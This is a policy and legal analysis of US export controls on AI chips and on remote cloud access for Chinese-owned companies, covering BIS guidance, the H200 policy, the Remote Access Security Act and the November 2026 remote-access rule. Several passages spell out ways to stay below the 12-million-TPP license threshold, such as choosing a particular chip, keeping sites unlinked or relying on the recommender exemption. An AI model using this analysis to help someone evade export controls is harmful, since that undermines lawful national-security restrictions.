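The scheme was never tested. On 13 May 2025, two days before most exporters had to comply, BIS told its staff not to enforce it and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. BIS did not formally rescind the rule until November 2026. In the meantime, operators in Southeast Asia without a Chinese parent could keep buying accelerators without a license.

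### The guidance of 13 May 2025

On the day it abandoned the Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) warned suppliers and cloud companies that some AI training for Chinese customers might already require a license. Its *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits...* (2025) relies on part 744 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which contains the end-use controls on weapons and military intelligence. Lawyers call these "catch-all" controls, and Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* labels the statement the "AI Model Catch All Policy".

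BIS presented the statement as an update to its earlier advisory opinions and named three activities that might need a license:

- shipping or transferring accelerators to a cloud operator that will use them to train models for a company headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau
- giving accelerators that an operator already has a new user or use, so that they train models for such a company
- supporting that training as a US person, which could include an American engineer at a foreign cloud company

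All three come with the condition that the person involved must know that the model will serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* stresses that knowledge has its usual broad meaning here. Still, knowing that a tenant is Chinese does not amount to knowing that its model will help design a missile. A supplier that expected ByteDance to train a video generator in Malaysia had no reason to apply for a license. The risk of needing one would have been much higher if the tenant had been China's National University of Defense Technology.

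The policy statement covers only training, and only when somebody has the necessary knowledge. Some summaries leave out the knowledge condition. For example, Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* refers to the use of chips for "training and inference of Chinese AI models".

The second activity on the list went further than BIS's older opinions, because an operator could need a license for an in-country transfer even if no chip moved. In May 2025, BIS applied this idea only to weapons and military intelligence. It later built on the idea to regulate ordinary commercial rentals.

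BIS also threatened to put foreign companies on the Entity List for training models that "could support" such uses, even if they had broken no rule. Operators in Malaysia or Indonesia probably found this more alarming than the license requirement, because BIS could list them without showing what they knew. A&O Shearman's *AI Diffusion Rule rescinded* notes that the guidance named foreign cloud providers, while earlier rules and guidance had referred only to American ones, though the Diffusion Rule's promises would have bound Japanese and Australian operators too.

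### Red flags and suggested promises

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) accompanied the policy statement and lists eleven red flags. Most are possible signs of smuggling, such as a customer that bought no advanced chips before October 2022 or a data center that cannot show it has enough power or cooling for its order. The last concerns renting and covers a cloud company that "does not or cannot affirm" that its users are not headquartered in China.

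BIS advised suppliers to check when a new customer was founded and who owns it, and to visit the data center or send an independent auditor. It suggested extra scrutiny for sites able to run more than 10 megawatts of servers with advanced chips, because such sites could give Chinese customers large amounts of computing power for training. A rack of 72 Blackwells draws roughly 120 kilowatts, so INF's 32 racks needed about 4 megawatts, well below the threshold.

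BIS also suggested that suppliers ask cloud companies to attest that they were not providing advanced chips to train models for companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau. The attestation did not mention weapons or military intelligence, so if every supplier had required it and every operator had honored it, Chinese companies could no longer have rented chips even for ordinary commercial training. But BIS offered it only as a best practice that suppliers could consider. Nvidia evidently did not make it a condition of sale, since it did not object to Aolani's plans for ByteDance the following year.

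INF's deal shows how little effect a red flag could have by itself. The racks were in Jakarta within five months of the guidance, and Aivres clearly knew that INF, the user, was headquartered in Shanghai, because it had introduced INF to Indosat. A careful supplier would then have asked what INF planned to compute. INF's answer, AI for finance and health, would not have triggered a license requirement unless the supplier had reason to disbelieve it.

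### H200 sales to China from January 2026

On 15 January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security began to review exports of some accelerators to China and Macau case by case instead of presuming denial. To qualify, a chip had to have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify, but a Blackwell chip has nearly twice the permitted TPP.

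Several conditions protect American supply. The exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay American orders, and the total computing power of the product it sends to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers have received. An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment before it leaves the United States.

The exporter must also obtain a description of the buyer's know-your-customer procedures and give it to BIS. Those procedures must prevent military users, military-intelligence users and parties on the Entity List from using the chips, including remotely. The restriction on remote use was a large change for the Entity List. A cloud company in Beijing that had bought H200s under the new policy could not accept a listed Chinese supercomputing center as a customer, although the center could still generally rent an H200 in Singapore.

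If the buyer plans to rent out the chips, the exporter must give BIS a list of intended IaaS users in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. The list must also include users elsewhere whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in one of those places, such as a Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company. BIS can see the names before it decides on the license, whereas the Diffusion Rule would have given it regular customer lists only from national validated end users.

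Cloud companies that buy the chips must also promise not to transfer weights trained on them to anyone the application did not disclose, unless BIS agrees. They must also promise not to give a barred party remote access, "directly or indirectly", to an algorithm trained on the chips. The second promise covers finished models, which the Diffusion Rule let operators offer freely. Read literally, the restriction on weights would also prevent a Chinese cloud company from publishing an open model it had trained on H200s. The rule has no exemption for publication, and it is unclear whether BIS intended that result.

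### Stricter terms in Beijing than in Johor

Suppose that in the spring of 2026 ByteDance runs some H200s in Beijing and rents Blackwells in Johor. If it wants to rent the H200s to another Chinese company, that company must be on the exporter's list and not on the Entity List. The Blackwells are about two and a half times as fast, but the operator in Johor did not need a license to buy them. It does not have to submit such a list and may generally rent them to anyone.

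The conditions on chips in China make sense on their own, because the United States has less influence over chip owners there and the Chinese military could more easily gain access to the chips. BIS was also relaxing a near-total ban on sales to China, so it could demand promises in return. Southeast Asian operators needed no license, so they were not asking BIS for anything.

BIS kept its presumption of denial for Chinese-owned companies outside China. ByteDance could therefore apply to buy H200s for use in Beijing, but BIS would normally refuse to license the same chips for its Singapore subsidiary.

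BIS wrote its most detailed remote-access conditions for chip sales to China, where it would find compliance hardest to check. Under the rule, BIS will "routinely confirm" the accuracy of exporters' certifications by any method it considers appropriate. But inspectors in China need the Chinese government's cooperation, and the buyer holds the records of remote users, so an exporter can pass on a customer list without knowing whether it is complete. The threat to refuse further sales may be more useful than these checks, provided that the buyer still wants American chips.

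### Who had to check, and when

| | AI Diffusion Rule | May 2025 guidance | January 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Exporters, chip owners and cloud operators | Suppliers, cloud operators and US persons | Exporters, and through them buyers in China and Macau |
| What triggers the duty to control remote use | Training a very large closed model for a customer from outside the 19 countries | Knowledge that a model will serve weapons or military intelligence | Applying to sell H200-class chips under the case-by-case policy |
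| Who checks the tenant | The operator, with reports to BIS from validated end users | The supplier and the operator | The buyer, with information passed to BIS by the exporter |
| Ordinary Chinese commercial tenant | Allowed for inference and smaller training runs | Allowed | Allowed if BIS approves the sale and the exporter has disclosed the tenant |
| Status in mid-2026 | Never enforced | In effect | In effect |

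In the Diffusion Rule, BIS asked operators to recognize a particular kind of training. The May 2025 guidance depended on the purpose of the finished model, which is even harder for an operator to see. The H200 policy mostly requires buyers to know who their tenants are and who owns them, which buyers can establish without looking at what the tenants compute.

BIS had long left such conditions out of chip licenses. The H200 policy included them, but only for data centers in China and Macau. In June 2026, the Washington think tank CNAS observed that cloud providers had no binding obligation to verify their customers or share customer information with the government (CNAS, 2026). A Chinese cloud company that had bought H200s under the policy would have been an exception.

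## The Remote Access Security Act

BIS could attach conditions to H200 sales because shipping a chip to China is an export, one of the three kinds of movement that the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) covers. The proposed Remote Access Security Act would add remote access as a fourth category. Members of Congress have introduced several versions of the bill since 2024, and as of early December 2026 there was no public sign that the Senate had voted on any of them.

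### What the bill would change

The version of the *Remote Access Security Act* that the House passed in January 2026 defines remote access as a foreign person's access to an item under US jurisdiction, through a network connection, from a different location than the item's. The definition applies only if the Secretary of Commerce determines that use of the item "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy. Most of the bill adds remote access to ECRA's provisions on licensing, penalties and enforcement. BIS could then require a license for a rental and penalize both the provider and the customer for unlicensed access.

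The bill would not restrict any remote access until BIS wrote a rule under it. Freshfields notes that it leaves BIS to choose the countries, items and controls. The House and Senate texts both leave ECRA's definition of an export unchanged, although Tan describes the bill as redefining exports. The existing license requirements for accelerators cover exports, reexports and transfers, so they would not automatically extend to remote access.

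FDD Action, an advocacy group, overstates the bill's effect in its endorsement, *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), which says that as a result of the bill "foreign adversaries can no longer reach controlled American technology" that they may not buy. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), another advocacy group, more accurately told Senate leaders in a letter that the bill imposes no new controls.

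The House text would require Commerce to keep the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee informed of any regulations it was planning. Commerce would have to explain the risk, how the regulations addressed it and how they might affect the US economy, but the committees could not veto the regulations.

### From the 2024 bill to the defense bill

The House first passed a *Remote Access Security Act* on 9 September 2024, as part of an effort led by Speaker Mike Johnson. According to Akin's *Remote Access Bill Passes House*, one stated aim was to keep Chinese customers from using American chips in the cloud to develop language models that might help modernize China's military. The bill stalled in the Senate and lapsed when that Congress ended. Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced a new version in April 2025.

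The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 51 votes to none. All four members who spoke in the floor debate on 12 January 2026 supported it, according to the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Gabe Amo of Rhode Island, who managed the Democrats' time, also criticized President Trump for dropping the AI Diffusion Rule without a replacement. The bill passed by 369 votes to 22, according to Wise, a lawyer at Crowell & Moring.

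Representative Baumgartner of Washington State, a cosponsor and one of the four speakers, told the House that remote access meant access by "foreign persons of concern" from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. That is the Senate's definition, and his explanation closely follows *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), a press release from Senator Dave McCormick's office. The House text applies to foreigners from any country, so some members may have voted for a broader power than they realized.

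McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, and Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, had introduced the Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025) that December, and it went to the Banking Committee. Baker McKenzie doubted the subject was politically important enough to get ordinary floor time in the Senate, but thought the House bill might pass by unanimous consent, a quick procedure that any senator can block. At the end of July 2026, Freshfields described the Senate bill as still pending and gave the legislation a "meaningful chance" of becoming law, possibly as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill.

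Lawler had already tried that route in June 2026, when he submitted an *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Lawler, 2026). It would have added the House text to the House defense bill, along with a requirement for an annual report on how the Chinese military's Cyberspace Force uses AI. The House Rules Committee chose a structured rule for the bill, so members could vote only on amendments the committee had selected. It is uncertain whether Lawler's was one of them.

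In the Senate, three other bills on chips and chipmaking equipment were due to go into the defense bill that July, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). The Remote Access Security Act was not among them. By mid-October the full House had passed its defense bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*). Negotiators could still add the remote access text to the final version. If they do not, and the Senate does not pass the Act separately before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

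A smaller bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to Commerce. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced it in June 2026, according to the IANS story *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). The bill would depend on companies' willingness to report their own paying customers, whereas Commerce's 2024 proposal would have made some reports compulsory.

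### How the two texts differ

| | House text (H.R. 2683) | Senate text (S. 3519) |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted users | Any foreign person | Governments of China, Iran, North Korea and Russia; companies located or headquartered there, or with an ultimate parent there; people under those governments' jurisdiction |
| Items | Anything under US export jurisdiction | Items on the Commerce Control List |
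| Services | Any network connection, including the internet and cloud services | IaaS only |
| User's location | Anywhere other than where the item is | Outside the United States, and other than where the item is |
| Risk the Secretary must find | Use of the item "could pose" a serious risk | Use of the item "has demonstrated" a serious risk |
| Expiry | None | Ten years after enactment |

The House's 2024 version of the bill covered only items on the Commerce Control List. The 2026 House text drops that limit, so it also covers EAR99 items, which are under US jurisdiction but not on the list. Most ordinary commercial goods and software are EAR99. Under the 2026 text, BIS could consider restricting remote use of almost any American product that people can use over a network, but it would have to find a serious risk before imposing a restriction.

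The Senate's definition of a restricted user resembles the headquarters test in the chip rules, so it would include the Singapore subsidiary of a company headquartered in Beijing. The definition treats Hong Kong and Macau as part of China, but its list of countries is shorter than Country Group D:5, which also contains Belarus and Venezuela.

The Senate's non-exhaustive examples of risky uses include training a model that makes it much easier to build weapons of mass destruction, using tools designed for offensive hacking, and conducting surveillance that undermines human rights. The risk requirement could cause trouble if "has demonstrated" means that someone must already have used the chips dangerously, because BIS would then have to wait for the kind of harm it wants to prevent. The requirement is much easier to meet if one dangerous use is enough to justify controls on a whole class of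 chips.

Both texts also leave "location" undefined. Suppose the Singapore subsidiary rents chips in a data center across town. It is using them remotely if "location" means a building, but not if it means a country. A building is the more natural reading, but a well-drafted law would define the term.

Chinese-owned companies inside the United States may be another gap. US law generally treats a company formed there as a US person, so a Beijing company's California subsidiary would probably not be a foreign person under the House text. The Senate definition would count the subsidiary because of its parent, but only when someone logs in from abroad. If its staff work in California and the chips are in Virginia, neither text appears to cover the rental.

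### Training a model on a managed platform

The Senate text uses the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) definition of infrastructure as a service (IaaS), under which customers can install their own software, including the operating system. With platform as a service (PaaS), the provider controls the operating system. IAPS objects that a company can train the same model on either type of service.

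Take a Shanghai company that wants to repeat DeepSeek-V3's final training run of about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. An H100 performs about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ dense 16-bit operations per second, so at 40 percent utilization the run takes:

3.3 × 10²⁴ ÷ (9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.40 × 3,600) ≈ 2.3 million chip-hours

The training run takes 47 days on 2,048 H100s and costs about $4.6 million at $2 per chip-hour. The company can rent 256 bare servers with eight chips each, install its own software and manage the run itself, or it can upload its data and training program to a managed platform, order 2,048 chips and collect the finished weights.

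Under the Senate text, BIS could require a license for the bare servers but not for the platform, even though the company gets the same model from the same chips either way. A cloud operator could turn bare servers into a platform by installing management software on them and selling access through that software. Customers might prefer this because they would need fewer engineers.

IAPS would therefore extend the Senate definition to PaaS, including managed services that let a customer "develop, train, fine-tune, or operate" an AI model, but keep it limited to the Commerce Control List. This would close the most obvious loophole. However, "operate" could also cover the many platforms that let customers run a ready-made model on the provider's machines, and those services are close to finished software.

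### Finished software and access to AI models

When someone abroad uses an American chatbot, the model's weights stay in the data center, so under BIS's 2014 opinion on cloud storefronts this is not an export of software. The House text could change that because it covers any network connection. BIS could treat either the model or the accelerator that computes the answer as the item the user accesses remotely. Either approach would let BIS require licenses for foreigners to use an American model if the Secretary found a serious risk.

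The House text defines remote access to include only access that is purposeful, knowing, reckless or negligent. Someone who uses a translation website with no reason to think about the hardware behind it might therefore fall outside the definition. The limit gives less protection to a company that knowingly subscribes to a particular American model, since the model itself could be the controlled item.

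The US government has already tried to restrict models through other powers. IAPS describes a letter in which the Secretary of Commerce told Anthropic, an American AI developer, that it needed a license to export, reexport or transfer its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to foreign nationals anywhere. The letter relied on controls for military-intelligence users and uses. It referred to sending or taking a model out of the United States "in any manner", but it is unclear whether that included letting a foreigner use one online. Anthropic shut off access to the models, which suggests it thought the letter might cover online use.

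Under the Senate text, ordinary access to a finished model would be outside BIS's new power because it is not IaaS. IAPS does not think the effect on models is reason enough to leave SaaS out. It argues that Congress could use the bill to define what BIS may control, so the government would rely less on powers designed for other purposes. Such a definition would be better than another ambiguous letter, but the House text doesn't contain one. The House bill, which supporters presented as a chip measure, could give BIS authority over much of the American AI industry's foreign business.

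### The case for controlling rental

Representative Bill Huizenga gave the simplest argument for the bill in the House debate: "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either." The best reply is that only an owner can hide chips or put them in weapons, so a government might reasonably ban sales but allow rental. But BIS also wants to slow the training of frontier models, and a long lease is almost as useful as ownership for training them.

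Supporters also argue that civilian AI work in China helps the military. In its letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation cites a review by CSET, the Georgetown research center, of thousands of AI-related contracts from the Chinese military. Nearly three-quarters of the suppliers were civilian companies without state ownership ties. The group also says that iFlytek, a company on the Entity List, used restricted Nvidia chips through cloud providers, as the Financial Times had reported.

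The CSET finding makes it hard to tell harmless tenants from military suppliers by their ownership, but it does not show that the suppliers rented chips or used them for their military contracts. The letter also mentions DeepSeek's alleged support for China's military, but DeepSeek is a poor example because it reportedly trained its models on stockpiled and smuggled chips. Public evidence linking a particular lease to a particular weapon or intelligence system is lacking, so the case for controls depends on what rented chips could be used for.

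A commercial version of the argument is that rented chips help Chinese developers catch up with American ones and take their customers. The letter quotes a Tencent vice president who called limited computing resources the company's most severe problem in AI. Nvidia replies that broad access to American compute keeps foreign developers in the American ecosystem. Both can be true, since a Chinese developer that rents Nvidia's chips and writes software for them helps Nvidia's business but may also build a model that takes customers from OpenAI.

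The bill could affect US bargaining power with China. According to Tan, the United States secured continued access to Chinese rare earths partly by suspending newly expanded export controls. Permission to buy an H200 is worth less in such talks if a Chinese company can rent a Blackwell in Malaysia. Restricting rental could make US chip licenses more valuable, and the bill would also let the US government threaten restrictions without imposing them.

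Tan also presents the opposite view, that the government can use this lever "only once" and should save it until Chinese AI becomes more threatening. As a claim about negotiation, this is too strong, because the United States has already suspended one set of controls in a truce and could reimpose it. The argument is more convincing about dependence, because a Chinese developer that has lost its rented chips and rebuilt its software for Huawei's may not come back when the restriction ends.

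### The case against

American intelligence agencies might lose a source of information if Chinese developers left American clouds, and Tan thinks Congress should find out how valuable that source is before it acts. But he also suspects that Chinese companies rent chips in other countries partly to avoid American surveillance. If he is right, the agencies already learn less from the best-known leases, which are in other countries, and would lose less if those leases ended. They could lose more if Chinese developers stopped using chips in the United States, where the bill would also change the law most.

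Retaliation is a more concrete danger. In 2025, after the United States extended its controls to majority-owned subsidiaries of restricted Chinese companies, China imposed sweeping restrictions on rare earth exports. Tan notes that American tariffs had also provoked China. He puts China's share of global magnet manufacturing at 93 percent, and the American defense industry depends on those magnets. Supporters can reply that China could use this threat against almost any export control, and that giving in each time would leave the United States with none. That reply is fair in principle, but the magnets would still be hard to replace.

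China may object to a bill long before it takes effect. In July 2026, when the three other chip bills seemed likely to be added to the defense bill, a Chinese embassy spokesman warned of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains, though Chow reports no response beyond this verbal protest.

Opponents also worry that customers will turn to Chinese suppliers. Tan says reviews by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, show that BIS is already stretched by its hardware controls. Cloud companies would therefore have to do most of the tenant checks, and some data centers might buy Chinese chips to avoid the cost. Few can do so soon because China has a severe shortage of AI chips for export, but the risk grows if that shortage ends. Tan expects Southeast Asia's co-location market to grow 42 percent faster than the rest of the world's over the next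 five to seven years, and American suppliers could lose that market.

Controls would reduce host countries' revenue and give the United States more authority over data centers on their soil. Operators in allied countries would also have to question customers their own governments allow them to serve. Wise expects the controls to disrupt cloud companies in general, whose compliance work has assumed for nearly twenty years that providing computing power is not an export.

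BIS could reduce these costs by regulating fewer rentals. Tan suggests starting with parties on the Entity List and their affiliates, auditing customers above a compute threshold, and examining only clusters large enough to train frontier models. He says BIS could also restrict only the chips that are barred from export, which would not affect film streaming or office software. A narrow rule would still require operators to know who their largest customers are. It would not satisfy governments that object to American jurisdiction in principle, but most ordinary customers of their data centers would notice no change.

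### What the bill would add to the November 2026 rule

BIS has now restricted large-scale remote access for Chinese-owned companies without the bill, using its existing power over chips in foreign data centers. The bill's most important addition would be power over data centers in the United States. If engineers in Shanghai log in to rented servers in Virginia, BIS could regulate the rental under either version of the bill. It could also require the customer renting the servers to get a license, even if the chips had not been transferred or put to a different use.

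The bill could also cover more than AI chips. IAPS mentions electronic design automation, the software engineers use to design chips. A Chinese company barred from downloading a controlled program might still be able to use it on the supplier's server. The House text would let BIS control this use, but the Senate text usually would not because it is restricted to IaaS.

A new law would also strengthen the legal basis for the existing controls. McCormick, the bill's sponsor, said in the Senate press release that BIS "has no authority to require a license" when bad actors use American chips remotely to train AI models. His example was a Chinese company renting chips in an overseas data center, which BIS later regulated. Tan had argued that BIS could control such rentals through conditions on chip exports, so McCormick's statement was probably too broad. Still, a company fighting a penalty under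 the November rule could quote it in its defense.

The House text, if enacted, would largely remove that argument for future rules. The Senate text might create a new one, because it defines remote access as IaaS, requires a demonstrated risk and ends the power after ten years. A tenant on a managed platform could argue that Congress had deliberately left its service uncontrolled, and that BIS could not use its older power over transfers to regulate that service. Congress could avoid the problem by adding a sentence that preserves BIS's existing powers over chips abroad, but neither text contains one.

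## The November 2026 rule on remote access

On 16 November 2026, BIS released the rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* without waiting for a new statute. The rule restricts large rentals to Chinese-owned companies by controlling the chips in foreign data centers. It took effect three days after its release, when the Federal Register published it.

BIS issued the rule as an interim final rule, so it binds companies immediately while BIS collects comments. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the rule is 132 pages long and cites a nonprofit's view that agencies often reserve this form for emergencies. BIS routinely uses it for chip controls, including the rules of October 2022 and October 2023 and the AI Diffusion Rule. ECRA exempts BIS from the usual duty to consult the public first. Companies can comment until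 19 January 2027, and BIS can revise the rule afterward.

### What triggers a license

The Bureau of Industry and Security put the control on rentals in a new section of the EAR, § 744.24. Anyone who exports, reexports or transfers an item within a foreign country needs a license if all of the following are true:

- The item is an accelerator, a server containing one, a related ".z" product, or associated software or technology.
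- The person has "knowledge" that the item will be used in a data center that gives a customer direct or indirect access to computing power.
- That access exceeds 12 million TPP in total.
- The customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau.

The rule uses the EAR's usual broad definition of knowledge. Aivres would clearly have had knowledge in the INF deal, because it found the tenant before it shipped the racks. It is harder for a supplier selling to a new operator with no customers yet, which has to judge the operator's likely customers from its plans, funding and owners.

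The word "indirect" covers access through intermediaries. Datasection's contract is apparently with a small Tokyo company, but Datasection would still be giving Tencent access if Tencent is behind the contract. The trigger is also the same whether the customer rents bare servers or a managed platform. The Senate's version of the Remote Access Security Act covers only bare servers, so the BIS rule is broader in this respect than the bill would allow.

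The rule's summary refers to "companies" headquartered in the restricted countries, while BIS's description of the trigger refers to "an entity", so the limit could apply to all of an operator's customers combined or to each one separately. If it applies separately, an operator could rent 750 H100s to each of ten Beijing start-ups without a license. If it applies to them combined, renting that many to a second start-up would exceed the limit. A cautious operator would assume that it has to add them up.

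An operator also has to add up the computing power of its sites if they are "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If an operator rents a Chinese-owned company 500 H100s in Johor and another 500 in Jakarta, each site provides about 7.9 million TPP, which is under the limit, but together they provide 15.8 million. The operator needs a license if the sites work as one system, but probably not if they are separate. This distinction makes sense for training, because sites that cannot share work cannot easily train one large model. It makes less sense for running finished models, which separate sites can do almost as well as linked ones.

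BIS requires data centers and chip exporters to perform "robust due diligence", including on any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in the restricted countries. This inquiry covers more than the license requirement does. A Singaporean customer with a 20 percent Chinese shareholder may have no Chinese parent, but the operator must identify the shareholder to establish that.

BIS will review applications case by case, with no presumption of denial. A Beijing company's Singapore subsidiary therefore still has a better chance of renting 1,000 H100s than of buying them, since BIS normally refuses the purchase. Treating rentals more leniently makes some sense if BIS attaches conditions to the licenses, such as regular reports on who is using the chips. But case-by-case review also means that the rule's effect will depend heavily on how many licenses BIS grants.

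### The exemption for recommender systems

The rule does not require a license for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products an online shop displays or the next video a viewer sees. BIS wrote that they "do not pose the same national security threat." According to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026), the customer must use the access only for such systems, and reporting requirements apply.

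ByteDance and Alibaba would clearly benefit from the exemption, because TikTok and Alibaba's shopping sites depend on recommendations. Both have also reportedly trained language models abroad. A ByteDance cluster in Malaysia that ranks videos during the day and trains Doubao at night would not qualify, but the operator might have trouble noticing the training. Recommenders and language models have also become more alike. In 2024 Meta described a recommender with 1.5 trillion parameters, built on an architecture closely related to that of language models. An operator that wants to rely on the exemption would have to inspect the tenant's software or trust what the tenant reports.

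### How many chips make 12 million TPP

The threshold covers different numbers of chips depending on the model. The following figures use the dense speeds on Nvidia's data sheets, at whichever precision gives the highest TPP:

| Chip | Dense operations per second | TPP per chip | Most chips within the threshold | In whole units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 624 trillion at 8 bits | 4,992 | 2,403 | 300 servers of 8 |
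| H100 or H200 | 1,979 trillion at 8 bits | 15,832 | 757 | 94 servers of 8 |
| B200 | 4,500 trillion at 8 bits | 36,000 | 333 | 41 servers of 8 |
| Blackwell in a GB200 rack | 5,000 trillion at 8 bits | 40,000 | 300 | 4 racks of 72 |
| Blackwell Ultra in a GB300 rack | 15,000 trillion at 4 bits | 60,000 | 200 | 2 racks of 72 |

For the GB200, the division comes out exactly:

12,000,000 ÷ 40,000 = 300

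The rule applies only above 12 million, so 300 of these chips are within the threshold and 301 are over it. The drafters may have set the threshold by multiplying this chip's figure by 300.

The GB300 shows a weakness of TPP. At 8 and 16 bits, the precisions developers mostly use for training, it is about as fast as the GB200. Its TPP is 50% higher because Nvidia made it faster at 4 bits, which mainly helps with running trained models. A tenant that wants to train as much as possible without a license would therefore do better with the GB200.

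The threshold is low compared with those in earlier rules. BIS's 2022 definition of a supercomputer took about 1,500 H100s to meet, and the AI Diffusion Rule would have let a company buy 1,700 a year under its exception for small orders. In its May 2025 guidance, BIS suggested extra scrutiny for sites with more than 10 megawatts of servers, while 300 Blackwells need only about half a megawatt.

### What a cluster just below the threshold can train

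A cluster's speed at 16 bits follows directly from its TPP, for any chip that reaches its highest TPP at that precision:

12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion, or 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second

At the 40 percent utilization assumed for INF's cluster, 90 days of training gives:

7.5 × 10¹⁷ × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations

This is about 70 percent of the compute in DeepSeek-V3's final training run. DeepSeek did much of that training at 8 bits, where the chips run twice as fast. At 8 bits and 30 percent utilization, the cluster reaches 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days, slightly more than DeepSeek used. At $2 per chip per hour, renting 757 H100s for that period costs about $3.3 million, which a small start-up could afford.

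DeepSeek-V3 is no longer a leading model, and the same cluster would need more than 200 years to complete the mid-2026 frontier training run extrapolated earlier. But the threshold limits only how fast a customer can compute, not the total, so a tenant that keeps the cluster busy for a year gets 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations without a license.

Other work needs much less computing power. This cluster would take about two hours to do the fine-tuning job that would take INF's cluster 16 minutes. It can also run a model like DeepSeek-V3 at about a million tokens per second at 10 percent utilization. BIS wrote that the rule prevents access to computing power at a level suitable for "training or running of advanced SI models". That is right about training the largest models but too strong about running them, since a cluster below the limit could serve a sizable company or a government office.

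### The known rentals under the new rule

All the large leases journalists have described are far above the threshold. The table below shows how the rule would apply if the operators ordered the same chips for the same tenants now. The last column covers the separate license requirement for shipments to five countries.

| Rental | Total TPP | Multiple of the threshold | License needed because of the tenant? | License needed because of the country? |
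|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech from Indosat, Indonesia | 92 million | 7.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Tencent from Datasection, Japan and Australia | Up to 540 million | Up to 45 | Yes | No |
| ByteDance from Aolani, Malaysia | 1.44 billion | 120 | Yes | Yes |
| ByteDance from Oracle, Malaysia | Not public | Not public | Almost certainly | No, because Oracle is American |

Tencent's share of Datasection's 15,000 B200s is uncertain, but even a tenth of them, or 1,500 chips, would total 54 million TPP, four and a half times the threshold.

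The developer whose engineers carried hard drives to Malaysia is a closer case. It rented about 300 servers, but the Journal did not name the chip. The cluster would have had 38 million TPP with eight H100s in each server, or 11.98 million, just below the threshold, with eight A100s.

### Why BIS controls the chip and not the rental

Under the new rule, renting out a chip is still not an export. BIS controls the earlier step of shipping the chip to a data center or putting it to a new use there, and considers what the data center will do with it. Supplying large volumes of compute to Chinese-owned companies is now on the list of uses that require a license, alongside building missiles and supporting military intelligence.

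BIS calls the control "a logical extension of existing controls." In a 2009 advisory opinion, it had already accepted that a condition on a computer's export could restrict who used it remotely, even though the computing service was outside the EAR. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* concludes that the new rule considerably narrows BIS's old position but does not completely overturn it. An American company that hosts ordinary software for foreign users can probably still rely on the older opinions.

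The control applies to the chip wherever it is, so it also covers foreign operators that have no other connection with the United States. The EAR often do not cover a foreign-made product if controlled American parts make up no more than a quarter of its value. Morrison Foerster reports that no such allowance exists here, so a server builder in Malaysia cannot remove an American accelerator from BIS's jurisdiction by mounting it in a locally made machine.

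The hardest legal question concerns changes of use. Suppose a Thai operator buys 2,000 H100s to serve Thai banks, loses the banks as customers and rents the chips to a company in Shenzhen. The chips don't move, but BIS requires a license before the rental, even from someone who had no part in the original purchase. BIS argues that putting the chips to a new use is an in-country transfer.

The operator could reply that the use has not changed, because it bought the chips to sell computing power and is still doing so. It could add that for 17 years BIS treated the cloud provider, not the customer, as the holder of the machines. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) refers to what "many perceive to be a gap" in BIS's authority over cloud computing, and says that this perception helped the bill pass the House. The operator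 could argue that Congress would not need to add remote access to the statute if the statute already covered it.

BIS's argument is stronger when it licenses a new shipment, because nobody doubts that it may ask what an exported item will be used for. It is weaker when the chips are already installed and only the customer renting them changes. A court may not decide the question for years, because ECRA exempts BIS from most ordinary lawsuits against agency rules. An operator would more likely raise the issue as a defense against a penalty, and few will want to risk their supply of chips to test the argument.

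The license requirement mostly does not apply to tenants, since they do not ship or transfer the chips. But a tenant that helped an operator avoid the requirement could also be liable under General Prohibition 10.

### Operators that already have Chinese customers

Operators that were supplying more than 12 million TPP to Chinese-owned companies before the rule appeared have 90 days from 19 November to get a license, which means until 17 February 2027. (Johnson describes the 90 days as time for companies with pending chip sales. Those have a different concession, a conditional 30 days for shipments already on the way.)

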